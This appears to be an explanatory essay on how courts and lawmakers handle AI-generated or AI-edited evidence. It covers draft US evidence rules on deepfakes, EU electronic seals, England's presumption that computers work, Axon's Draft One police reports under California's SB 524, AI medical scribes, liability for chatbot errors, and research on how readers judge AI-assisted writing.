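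Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, argued that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that copying a phone's contents with a program may need no expert, but that if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool to find out who was connected to whom, the result is an opinion and should meet the standard for opinions.

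The Department of Justice would prefer to have no Rule 707. It argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges can already demand an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law group, accepts the rule's aim but argues in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. The worry is understandable, because a rule that specifies how AI evidence can be admitted without a witness may encourage parties not to call one. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and defence lawyers, warns in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that even if AI evidence satisfies the judge, it may be hard to test in front of the jury with no expert to cross-examine. The revised draft partly addresses this by normally requiring an expert, but only for the judge's decision on whether to admit the evidence.

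Rule 707 would probably not apply to the pump summary. It covers AI output only if the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony, and nobody needs expertise to read a one-sentence email and report its contents. The rule would matter if the customer used AI to read ten thousand of the supplier's emails and conclude that the supplier had known about a seal shortage.

### Rule 901(c) and suspected fakes

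Draft Rule 901(c) covers evidence that one party presents as genuine and the other calls an AI fake. It has two steps:

1. The party that objects must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the objector succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

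The second step raises the standard. Under the present rules, a video can usually go to the jury if a witness recognises the people in it, even if the other side has good reason to think it is fake. Under the draft, that would not normally be enough, because a person can honestly recognise someone in a deepfake. If the judge admits the item, the objector can still try to persuade the jury that it is false.

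Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, gave three reasons for treating AI fakes differently from old-fashioned forgeries: they are easy to make, hard to detect and, as sound or video, very persuasive to jurors. Other members replied that judges have always dealt with forgeries and that offering a fake is a crime, which deters people. The Department of Justice predicted that the rule would invite deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. It also noted that if AI fakes really are undetectable, the objector can never complete the first step. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, answered that an objector can point to other signs, such as the device an item came from or its place among genuine files. Judge Furman worried instead that the first step might be too easy, because a defendant could simply swear that he was not the person in the video.

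The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges. Of the 931 who replied (45%), only 15 had so far faced a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a claim, much as the draft does, and a narrow majority wanted the rules to change.

The draft applies to text as well as pictures, so it could cause problems for honest rewriting. An AI tool chose some words of the supplier's email, and such an email might one day carry a watermark that proves it. Suppose the supplier tries to disown the email by offering the watermark as evidence that generative AI fabricated it "in part". A judge should reject the argument, because the committee's explanatory note equates fabricated items with inauthentic ones, and a polished email that the supplier sent is still the supplier's. But the draft's text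 doesn't mention ordinary editing. If the judge did move on to the second step, the customer could rely on the server's signature and the supplier's own mail logs.

### Boston and after

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish either rule for comment. It planned instead to question AI experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, scheduled for 15 October in Boston (*Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, 2026). That day OpenAI told the judiciary that there may never be a scientific way to detect every fake, even with further progress, according to 台灣大紀元's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026) ("AI videos pass for real; OpenAI says it may be hard to catch them all"). IBTimes UK reports a similar warning from Meta. If detectors won't work, a judge has more reason to require evidence of an item's origin, but the objector will find it harder to complete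 the first step.

The project seems to have lost momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid disagreement over the burden on lawyers and even how to define AI. In late November, scholars still described both rules as under consideration. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, and waiting for the autumn meeting added a year.

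### Judging by eye

All these rules rely on judges and juries to recognise a genuine item, or at least to know when they can't. Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University tested that assumption by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify each of 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports their results.

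Overall, people did slightly worse than they would have done by guessing:

| Type of item | Accuracy | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |

Legal training made no difference. Participants were most confident about the type of item they judged least accurately. The test made them less confident, but the drop had little to do with how badly each person had done. A juror's certainty is therefore a poor guide to whether the juror is right.

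The result for text is bad for the supplier. A polished email is genuine, but a jury might distrust it because it has the smooth, generic wording that people associate with AI. Participants also had only two categories to choose from, and the pump email belongs partly in each, since a person sent it and a model chose some of its words.

The experiment was a harder test than a trial, because participants had to classify items, while jurors would hear from the employee, see the rest of the thread and learn about the server's signature. The study is therefore good evidence that appearance is a poor guide to authenticity, and weaker evidence that juries reach the wrong verdict. The Florida State team's proposal follows from the stronger finding. If an objector gives a specific reason to believe that AI generated or materially altered an item, the party offering it would have to prove authenticity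 to the judge on the balance of probabilities. Judges would routinely consider technical tests, provenance, the chain of custody and expert help, without treating any one of them as decisive. The proposal is easier to trigger than the committee's draft, which requires evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. It also covers alteration, which would bring more rewritten messages under scrutiny.

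### Signatures and seals in Europe

European Union law relies more on how someone signed a message than on what a judge or jury makes of it. The eIDAS regulation of 2014 distinguishes a person's electronic signature from the electronic seal of a company or other organisation. A court may not refuse either as evidence merely because it is electronic. The strongest kind, called "qualified", requires an approved signing device and a certificate from a provider that the authorities supervise.

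A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and that their origin is correct, and a qualified time stamp creates a presumption that the date and time are accurate. The opponent then has to disprove these facts, whereas in an American court the party offering the message would have to prove them. A 2024 amendment added qualified archiving services. A document is presumed intact and correct in origin for as long as the provider of such a service keeps it.

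The pump email would get none of these benefits. Its DKIM signature is at most an ordinary seal, because no supervised provider has certified the key. The customer could still offer the signature as evidence, and the judge would decide how much weight to give it. If the supplier had put a qualified seal on the email, a court would presume that the company had issued exactly those words, including the condition "provided the seals arrive this week".

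A qualified seal on the summary would add little. If the mail company sealed every summary, the court would presume that the line came from the mail company and that nobody had changed it since, but the supplier disputes neither point. The presumption could do harm if a judge or an opponent took "correct origin" to mean that the line correctly reflected the email it summarized.

### The English presumption about computers

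English civil courts admit hearsay, and a judge normally sits without a jury, so the customer would have little trouble getting the summary considered. The judge would decide how much weight to give it. Under the Civil Procedure Rules, a party that receives a document from the other side during disclosure is taken to accept that the document is authentic unless the party serves notice asking for proof. If the supplier overlooked the saved summary among several hundred files, it could be taken to have admitted that the line was genuine, though not that it was accurate.

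English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In criminal cases, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement, reasoning that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry. Parliament repealed it in 1999, so the presumption now applies in criminal cases too.

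The Post Office scandal showed how the presumption can fail. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, based on shortfalls reported by an accounting system, Horizon. Defendants who said the software was wrong needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, held the records. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024.

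In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to focus on evidence that software generates and to leave out material that a device only records, such as messages between people. This distinction works well for the pumps, because the email is recorded and the summary is generated, so the summary would get closer scrutiny. It works less well if a tool has polished the email, because software then generated some of the wording of a message between people.

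The Law Commission's reasoning fits AI summaries badly. The error in the pump summary was not obvious, since the line looked ordinary, and it did not come from wrong data, since the email was right. It is not even clear that the mail program malfunctioned, since it was supposed to shorten the email and did. If a party has to prove a malfunction, the software company may agree that the result was unfortunate but deny that anything went wrong. The best evidence against the presumption is the source text, and the supplier has a copy, an advantage that the people the Post Office prosecuted did not have.

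English courts are also beginning to deal with witnesses who use AI to rewrite their evidence. The practice direction on written evidence already requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes recommendations from November on the use of AI for witness statements and expert evidence. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has since told experts to be open about their use of AI, in line with the Civil Justice Council's advice. Disclosure helps the court, but a witness who signs a false statement without an honest belief in its truth can still face contempt proceedings. A witness who types "I think the date was firm" and uses a tool to tidy the sentence should check that "I think" is still there before signing.

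## Who keeps the draft and who answers for the words

A witness who tidies a statement with AI can save what they typed first. But Draft One, a popular AI tool that police use to write reports, deleted its draft once the officer closed the window. Its maker, Axon, also makes Tasers and is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. California has since required police to keep the first draft, and Axon has changed the product.

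According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software transcribes body camera audio, and an officer can request a draft five minutes after the recording stops. The officer selects the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and a length of up to 800 words, and can add details by speaking or typing. A language model then writes the narrative, usually in the first person, and leaves a bracketed "INSERT" where the recording lacks information. The officer corrects the text, types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection, and copies it into the department's records system.

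The model uses only the audio, so it can mistake background noise for events. Cushing, Maass and Masnick, who write for the news site Techdirt, describe an AI-drafted report in Utah that said an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing nearby. That error was easy to spot. It is harder to notice when a report records a suspect's "yeah" as an admission, when the suspect only meant "I'm listening."

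### The missing draft

A July 2025 investigation of Draft One by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that police departments had no record of which sentences came from the software and which from the officer, so nobody could show the source of a false statement. EFF later pointed out that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could blame the AI. A defence lawyer would struggle to prove otherwise.

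Axon had left the draft out deliberately. One of its product managers said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every version either. EFF replied that one person writes all the drafts in a word processor, whereas Draft One combines the work of two parties. EFF has the better argument, because an officer can explain their own earlier wording but not the model's.

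Axon was also collecting some of the information its customers lacked. Under an improvement programme that departments could opt out of, Axon (2025) compared the generated drafts with the reports officers submitted and stored the results. In its written reply to questions about Draft One, Axon emphasised transparency and controls that keep officers "in-the-loop". Those controls concern whether an officer read the draft, not who wrote each sentence.

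A simple disclosure made AI-assisted reports easier to find. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a disclosure in each report, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

### California's SB 524

SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, as KVPR (2025) reported, and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the text, which requires police departments to do the following:

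- Name every AI program used, and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
- Have the officer sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- Keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report.
- Keep a log, for the same period, of who used the AI and which recordings went into the report.

Under the law, a draft is also not an officer's statement. A defence lawyer can use it to ask which words the officer changed, but can't present it as the officer's first account. This matches how the polished pump email was treated in court, where the words became the supplier's statement because an employee adopted them.

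Axon responded with a setting, announced for December 2025, that keeps the first draft. The setting is off by default, and a good deal is still missing when it is on:

| Material | Does the software keep it? |
|---|---|
| Camera recording | Yes, for as long as the department keeps that evidence |
| Details the officer spoke or typed for the model | No, only a note that the officer provided some |
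| The AI's first draft | Only if the department turns the setting on |
| The officer's successive edits | No |
| Who requested the draft and who signed | Yes |

The second row matters most for provenance. Axon tells officers not to worry about phrasing when they add details, because Draft One will polish them. If the department allows it, an officer can produce a draft from those notes alone, without a recording. The officer's own words are then the source text, and the software discards them. The earliest surviving version is already rewritten, so nobody can check whether "I think he had a knife" became "he had a knife".

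One of the deletion settings can also conflict with California law, because it deletes drafts when the recordings behind them expire and the state requires a draft to be kept as long as the report. Axon warns departments that keep reports longer than recordings not to use this setting. An officer who types a report and asks a chatbot to polish it seems to fall outside SB 524, since the law applies to systems that draft from camera recordings or dictation. The legal note *SB 524* likewise points out that the law doesn't cover every use of AI.

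So far the clearest effect of the law is on the software, and it hasn't put every department off AI reports. San Diego's police made headlines earlier in 2026 for banning them, but on 31 July they asked companies for information about a tool to help write reports, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. Officers would have to keep control of the content (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The head of the officers' union opposes the idea for now (McWhinney, 2026, *Head of Cop Union Opposes AI-Police Reports -- For Now*).

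A case in Arizona shows the limits of disclosing AI use without a draft. In November 2026, an officer in Gilbert stated in an arrest narrative that Draft One had generated it and that the officer had reviewed it. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel gave the narrative limited weight because it did not show how much the AI had contributed. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that he also rejected the most serious charge, mainly because the narrative described no specific threat.

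Prosecutors had just emailed police a template for better disclosures, which Grigg (2026) obtained for *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. In the template, the officer states that AI was used "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation and clarity, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. That might be true of a tool that only polishes text, but it is hard to reconcile with Draft One, which selects the facts for its first version from a recording. An officer who signed the statement after using Draft One could create a worse problem than the one the commissioner complained about. If the first draft had been filed with the report, the commissioner could have used it to answer his question directly.

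### Medical notes, minutes and archives

Doctors have been quicker than police to let software write for them, using "ambient scribes" that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, tells clinicians who use a human or AI scribe to sign the entry, but they needn't record who or what transcribed it. In California, AI-written messages to patients about their health must carry a disclaimer unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A doctor's review therefore removes the duty to disclose, much as an editor's review does under the EU's rules. Police officers in California have to both review and disclose.

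The stricter rule for police makes sense because the suspect has no part in writing the report and may go to jail because of it. Patients also suffer from wrong notes. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases in about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's speech recognition system, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance by describing violence. That autumn the Associated Press reported that Nabla, a company whose medical scribe used the system, erased the original audio for data safety reasons. A clinician who signed such a note could check it only against memory.

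Minutes have an older safeguard, approval by people who attended the meeting. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, board minutes authenticated by the chair are evidence of what happened, whoever drafted them, and the company must keep them for at least ten years. The pump summary never had such a check, and an AI summary sent to every participant a minute after the meeting doesn't have one either. People may act on that summary before anyone approves the minutes.

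Archives' rules on recordings assume that a person takes the minutes. The US National Archives' General Records Schedule 5.2 lets federal agencies destroy recordings made for detailed minutes once the minutes exist, unless the agency needs them for legal reasons or as evidence of a decision. That was reasonable when the person who wrote the minutes had sat through the meeting. If a model wrote them, the recording may be the only way to check whether "we could fund this" became "we will fund this". Federal rules also treat a draft as a record if staff circulated it for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain a decision. An AI summary emailed to a whole team could qualify, even if somebody corrects it later. The National Archives of Australia likewise treats what officials produce with AI at work as government records.

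### Three candidates for the pumps

Police and medical rules make the person who approves a text responsible for it. This works for the polished pump email, which an employee chose to send, but not for the summary, which nobody approved. The rule can also be unfair when reviewers must approve texts as a condition of their job and have little time to read them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails.

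A second option is to hold the organisation that deploys the tool responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the answer, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt, who had saved a screenshot, won C$650.88 in damages. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault.

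If the supplier had put the false line on its own order-tracking page, the supplier would answer for it by the same reasoning. In the actual dispute, the customer's firm deployed the mail program, so the firm would pay for its own idle crew. That seems fair, because the firm could have turned the feature off and its employee could have opened the email with one click. The employee has a better excuse than the firm, particularly if the IT department switched summaries on without warning. Where neither the author nor the reader chose the rewriting, as when X automatically translates a Korean post, the platform is the deployer.

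The third candidate is the model's provider, the only party that can correct a habit, such as dropping conditions, for all users at once. People have begun to sue providers for defamation. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview included the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google that October over false accusations about him in its models' answers. American law protects platforms from liability for information that someone else provides, and a central question is whether this protection covers sentences that Google's own model wrote. Neither court had ruled on that question by the end of 2025.

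OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had invented embezzlement allegations against the radio host Mark Walters when a journalist asked it to summarise a lawsuit. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings about errors and on the journalist's quick discovery that the story was false. Both points would weaken the pump customer's case if the mail program displayed a warning, although the customer, unlike the journalist, believed the line and spent money.

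The pump customer would have trouble recovering that money from the mail company anyway, because software contracts usually limit liability for such losses. The EU's new product liability directive covers software put on the market from 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not firms for idle crews. Providers can also have an interest in what the text says. Axon's software may draft a report about an officer's use of an Axon Taser, and in August 2026 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, raised the concern that a vendor may care how its products are described in reports.

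No single party answers for both messages. The person who approved the polished email answers for it, backed by the supplier's firm, and the customer's firm is the best choice to answer for the summary. A provider should answer at least for defects it knew about and did not fix, though a customer would need evidence from many summaries to show such a defect.

### Whom readers credit and blame

Readers also assign responsibility, and they don't follow legal categories. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung had people hold a text conversation that went either well or badly, half on an ordinary messaging app and half on one that suggested short AI-written replies. When the conversation failed, participants with the AI app held the other person less responsible because they assigned some of the responsibility to the AI. They also trusted their partner more. This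 suggests that a customer who knew about the summary tool might blame the supplier less, but the pump customer didn't think about the tool until after the quarrel began.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which some pairs of strangers received suggested replies while they discussed a policy issue. The suggestions made up about one in seven messages. People who used more of them seemed more cooperative to their partners because the wording was cheerful. But partners who suspected someone of using the suggestions rated that person worse.

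Readers penalize AI help most where they look for effort. Cardon and Coman (2025), in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, surveyed 1,100 professionals about messages from managers written with different amounts of AI help. 83% considered the manager sincere when AI had helped a little, compared with 40% to 52% when it had done much of the work. Liu, Kang and Wei (2024) asked 208 adults to imagine a friend's supportive reply. Participants thought the friend had made less effort if AI had helped, but they also minded help from another person, so part of the penalty is for outsourcing in general. Glikson and Asscher (2023) also found that people considered an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had used AI to translate it.

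*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who said nothing. Students' trust in a professor who disclosed using AI for grading fell by 16%. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. A person who expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason to keep quiet, which is an argument for compulsory disclosure where the stakes are high. Fenzel's ruling is only one official's judgement, but there too, open disclosure lowered the weight given to a document. Schilke and Reimann's experiments mostly measured trust in the sender and used hypothetical messages, so they are weak evidence of how a customer would behave after losing money.

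### What it costs to keep everything

Storage is the smallest cost of keeping drafts. An 800-word draft takes about 5 kilobytes, so drafts for all 3,000 Palm Beach reports would fit in about 15 megabytes, roughly the size of an hour of compressed speech. Police already keep recordings as evidence, and those take far more space.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a first draft made from camera audio can include a neighbour's name or a medical detail that the officer rightly removed. When a department using Axon's records system redacts a narrative to seal part of a case, the software deletes the entire original AI draft unless someone downloads it first. The deletion protects the neighbour but destroys evidence of who wrote what.

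Lawsuits can also expose stored drafts. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations users had deleted. The order covered people who had no part in the case, and the obligation lasted until September. If the supplier's writing tool saved every abandoned version of the pump email, the customer's lawyers could ask for them and use against the supplier a careless sentence the employee had rejected. American firms can generally delete routine data until they expect a lawsuit, and a court may presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only if the firm deleted it to keep it from the other side. A sensible compromise for the supplier is to keep the typed sentence and the sent one together for as long as it keeps the email, and to delete the discarded versions.

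A signature can become a formality, especially as paperwork increases. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) raised the possibility that officers would rely too much on AI and review its drafts less carefully. Axon lets departments insert obvious errors in a draft, such as a mention of a spy ring of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Departments can also require officers to change 10% to 40% of the words, though moving words around counts as changing them. An officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for a signature. EFF also found that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

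An officer can delete the squirrels after a quick skim, so they don't test whether the officer would notice "will" where the recording has "can". Axon's software could plant that kind of error too, because it knows where it put each one and could block the report until the officer fixed it. Officers would then have to read more slowly, which would reduce the time savings that departments buy the tool for. But a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that Draft One didn't make report writing faster.
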